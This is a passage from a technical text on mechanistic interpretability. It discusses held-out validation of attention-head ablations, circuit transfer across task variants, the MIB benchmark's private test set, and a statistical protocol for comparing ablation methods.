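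The last two rows test whether the heads matter specifically for copying. In GPT-2 small, the difference of 0.139 nats implies that removing a selected head also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by 0.273 nats, about two-thirds as much as for copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, giving a p-value of 0.078. Huang then committed to a single rerun with 500 prompts per task. The selected heads again beat both kinds of control, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

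The DistilGPT2 heads did pass the specificity test, with a p-value of 0.001. But neither model could do the arithmetic control task at all, so a control task that the model performs well would better test whether the heads are specific to copying.

Huang places these results on a ladder of causal claims, and each permits a different one:

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The ranking is stable across halves | The order of the heads depends little on which 100 prompts researchers use |
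| The held-out effect exceeds both controls | Zeroing these heads harms copying more than zeroing arbitrary heads, even from the same layers |
| The specificity result weakens in the rerun | For GPT-2 small, no claim that the heads serve copying in particular |

These results don't show that the five heads carry out induction. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage could disrupt many later computations. Huang also used only one random split. The only ablation method was zero ablation, so part of the effect may be spoofing.

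*ObserverBench* (2026) describes a stricter design with more stages. The researchers ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attended to the right value over distractors, then mean-ablated only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts. They selected eight heads by the lower end of each effect's confidence interval rather than its average, which penalises effects that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they compared ablating these eight with ablating similar heads from the same layers on 256 new prompts. Ablating the selected heads did much more damage, and a zero-ablation check specified in advance gave the same ordering.

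### A replicated effect is not yet a role

Larger studies have also found components that matter on held-out data without being specific to one task. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples per task to find circuits, then ablated those circuits on 200 other examples. For most tasks, this hurt performance more than ablating random sets of the same size and composition. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. MLPs made up more than 90% of some of these circuits, so the result may be due more to MLPs that every task needs than to attention heads.

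Even when ablating a head mainly affects one kind of task, the result doesn't establish the head's role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

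If that head makes the model add, inserting its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the addition answer more likely. Doing so raised that answer's log-probability by 1.209 nats, but inserting activations from a subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The activations therefore transferred something broader than the choice of operation. Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the roughly eight combinations of model and question type that received the full test. The method did recover some transferable states in other settings, although that doesn't prove it would have detected one here.

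### Kinds of new data

Huang's held-out prompts were new, but they came from the same generator and word list as the discovery prompts. Other tests change more:

| Held-out data | Example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the same distribution | New sequences made from the same words | That the result depends on the particular prompts |
| New templates or variants | The same task with the names in a different order | That it depends on one form of the task |
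| New domains | Science questions for an explanation derived from stories | That it depends on one kind of text |

An explanation that fails on new templates or domains may still correctly describe how the model handles one kind of input.

### Circuits across variants of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the second kind of transfer. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts for each. Some IOI variants changed the order of the names, added a third person or replaced the names with letters. For every variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the model's edges.

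To test transfer from variant $i$ to variant $j$, they ran both circuits on the test prompts for $j$ and measured the shortfall in faithfulness:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random resamples of the variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on each and recorded the difference. After 2,000 repetitions, they took the 95th percentile of the absolute differences as the floor. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. They counted a transfer as a failure only if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

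Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, 43 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither, for a total of 100 failures in 272 tests. If all the circuits were equally faithful, we would expect only about seven failures by chance, so noise in the test prompts can't explain the result. However, the floor keeps each circuit fixed, so it leaves out the variation from finding the circuit again on different discovery prompts. But it is probably too strict in another respect, because both circuits run on the same prompts and some of their errors should cancel.

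One of the largest failures involved a list of eight objects in boxes. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A test set that repeated the original question format would not have revealed this drop.

Pooling different prompts can also hide the problem. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mixture of arithmetic and object-in-box questions. It scored 0.92 on held-out arithmetic questions and 0.70 on held-out box questions. The circuit found using only arithmetic scored −0.17 on box questions, and the one found using only box questions scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit apparently combined two mechanisms, which a single average score would not have shown.

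Makou and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they varied only how common the words were. For each frequency group, they used 1,050 sequences to find circuits, 225 for validation and 225 for testing. They chose the size threshold on a mixed-frequency group to avoid favouring any one frequency. Circuits from different groups contained somewhat different edges, but so did circuits found on different samples from the same group. When they tested a circuit on another sample from its own group, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the original sample.

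They also swapped activations between prompts from different frequency groups. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a group. They conclude that structural differences alone do not show that a model uses different mechanisms. Their procedure can detect functional differences, since it found them in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

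The two studies are compatible. Sequence completion is the task in Rai and colleagues' experiment that is closest to Makou and colleagues' copying, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions. The variants that failed changed the structure of the prompt more. Edge overlap also predicted transfer poorly in Rai and colleagues' experiment, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

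Transfer between frequency groups was also imperfect. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because all of their circuits had the same share of edges.

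### From stories to question answering

Hayes and colleagues tested their attention programs on a new domain, question answering instead of simple stories. Accuracy held up when programs replaced 30–40% of heads, but deleting heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were replaced or deleted in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. For GPT-2, the preserved accuracy is therefore no evidence that the programs capture what the heads do. Perplexity on the original stories is a more sensitive measure. Programs raised it less than deletion did at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

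Each benchmark score came from 200 questions. An accuracy of 50% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a modest loss on any one benchmark could go unnoticed.

### Private test sets

Researchers who test their own methods can adjust them after seeing the test results. *MIB* prevents this by keeping one of its two test sets private. Users develop a method on the training data, tune it on the validation data and try it on the public test set. They then upload their circuits, and the benchmark's organisers score the circuits on prompts that the users never see.

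| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Easy science questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |

The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Every prompt also has a fixed counterfactual, so no one can improve a score by choosing a more favorable one. The protection weakens if users submit many versions and keep the best, since each score gives them some information about the private prompts.

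Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives CMD, where zero means that the circuits match the full model at every size:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
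| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Competition entry: improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Competition entry: combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |

Among the original methods, attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. Circuits found with counterfactual values beat those found with means or optimal constants. But *MIB* also used counterfactual values for the evaluation and acknowledges that this favours circuits found the same way, so the result doesn't show that counterfactual ablation is better in general.

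The improved edge selection was one of the strongest entries. It reduced selection noise by resampling the training data and discarding edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful. It still did much worse than the older methods on colour questions in Llama. The combination of four methods had the best CPR, but Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner. They did not compare how much computation the methods needed. Many of the leading scores differ by only 0.01 and have no confidence intervals, so small differences in rank mean little.

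A second part of the benchmark tests methods that locate a concept inside an activation. DAS did best among the original methods, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. In the competition, one team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions, which raised the average score in Llama-3.1 8B from 75% to 83–84% on a test about which continent a city is on. Arad and colleagues caution that flexible functions can find concepts that the model doesn't use. Held-out data can't rule this out, because a function that has learned to compute the concept may also work on new inputs.

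### A protocol for comparing two ablation methods

Suppose researchers want to know which of two preserving ablations, A and B, better captures what a head does. A fair comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, fix the head, the place of the cut, the token positions, the metrics and the replacement values. For example, use KL divergence with mean ablation as the primary test. Add the absolute change in loss and the logit difference as further metrics, and resampling and an optimal constant as further replacements.
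2. Divide the data into 60% for fitting, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Keep all text from one document in the same part and, for artificial prompts, keep related versions together.
3. Give both methods the same fitting data, the same number of directions or other retained parts, and the same number of settings to try.
4. Choose each method's settings on the validation data, then freeze them.
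5. Run both methods and a full ablation on every test prompt, using the same replacement draws.
6. Calculate the difference between the methods on each prompt, then the average difference and its confidence interval.
7. Repeat the test on new templates and a new domain, and report each result separately.

Equal tuning budgets matter even with a separate test set. If researchers try fifty settings for method A and one for method B, testing on held-out data will reveal any settings that scored best by luck, but A will still have the advantage of more tuning.

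The paired differences in step 6 remove much of the variation between prompts. Let $D_i^A$ and $D_i^B$ be the KL divergences on prompt $i$, and $d_i = D_i^A - D_i^B$. If the two divergences have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Suppose two methods' per-prompt results each have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, have a correlation of 0.9 and differ by 0.005 nats on average. Testing both methods on the same 400 independent prompts gives a standard error of 0.0011 nats for the average paired difference, so the difference is about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Testing each method on a separate set of 400 prompts would give a standard error of 0.0035 nats, and the same difference would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

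To compare the methods by effect explained, divide by the average divergence under the full ablation:

$$E_A - E_B = \frac{\overline{D^B} - \overline{D^A}}{\overline{D^{\text{full}}}}$$

Researchers can get an interval by resampling the test data many times and recalculating the whole expression each time. For ordinary text, they should resample whole documents rather than individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. The interval treats the fitted methods as fixed, so researchers would need to repeat steps 2 to 6 with several random splits to see how much the result depends on the fitting data.

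Three metrics and three replacement values give nine comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The comparisons will be correlated in practice, which lowers that figure. Researchers should still report all nine and base the main conclusion on the primary test.

To conclude that the methods are equally good, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider negligible, for example two percentage points of effect explained. They then need to find that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin, not just that it includes zero.
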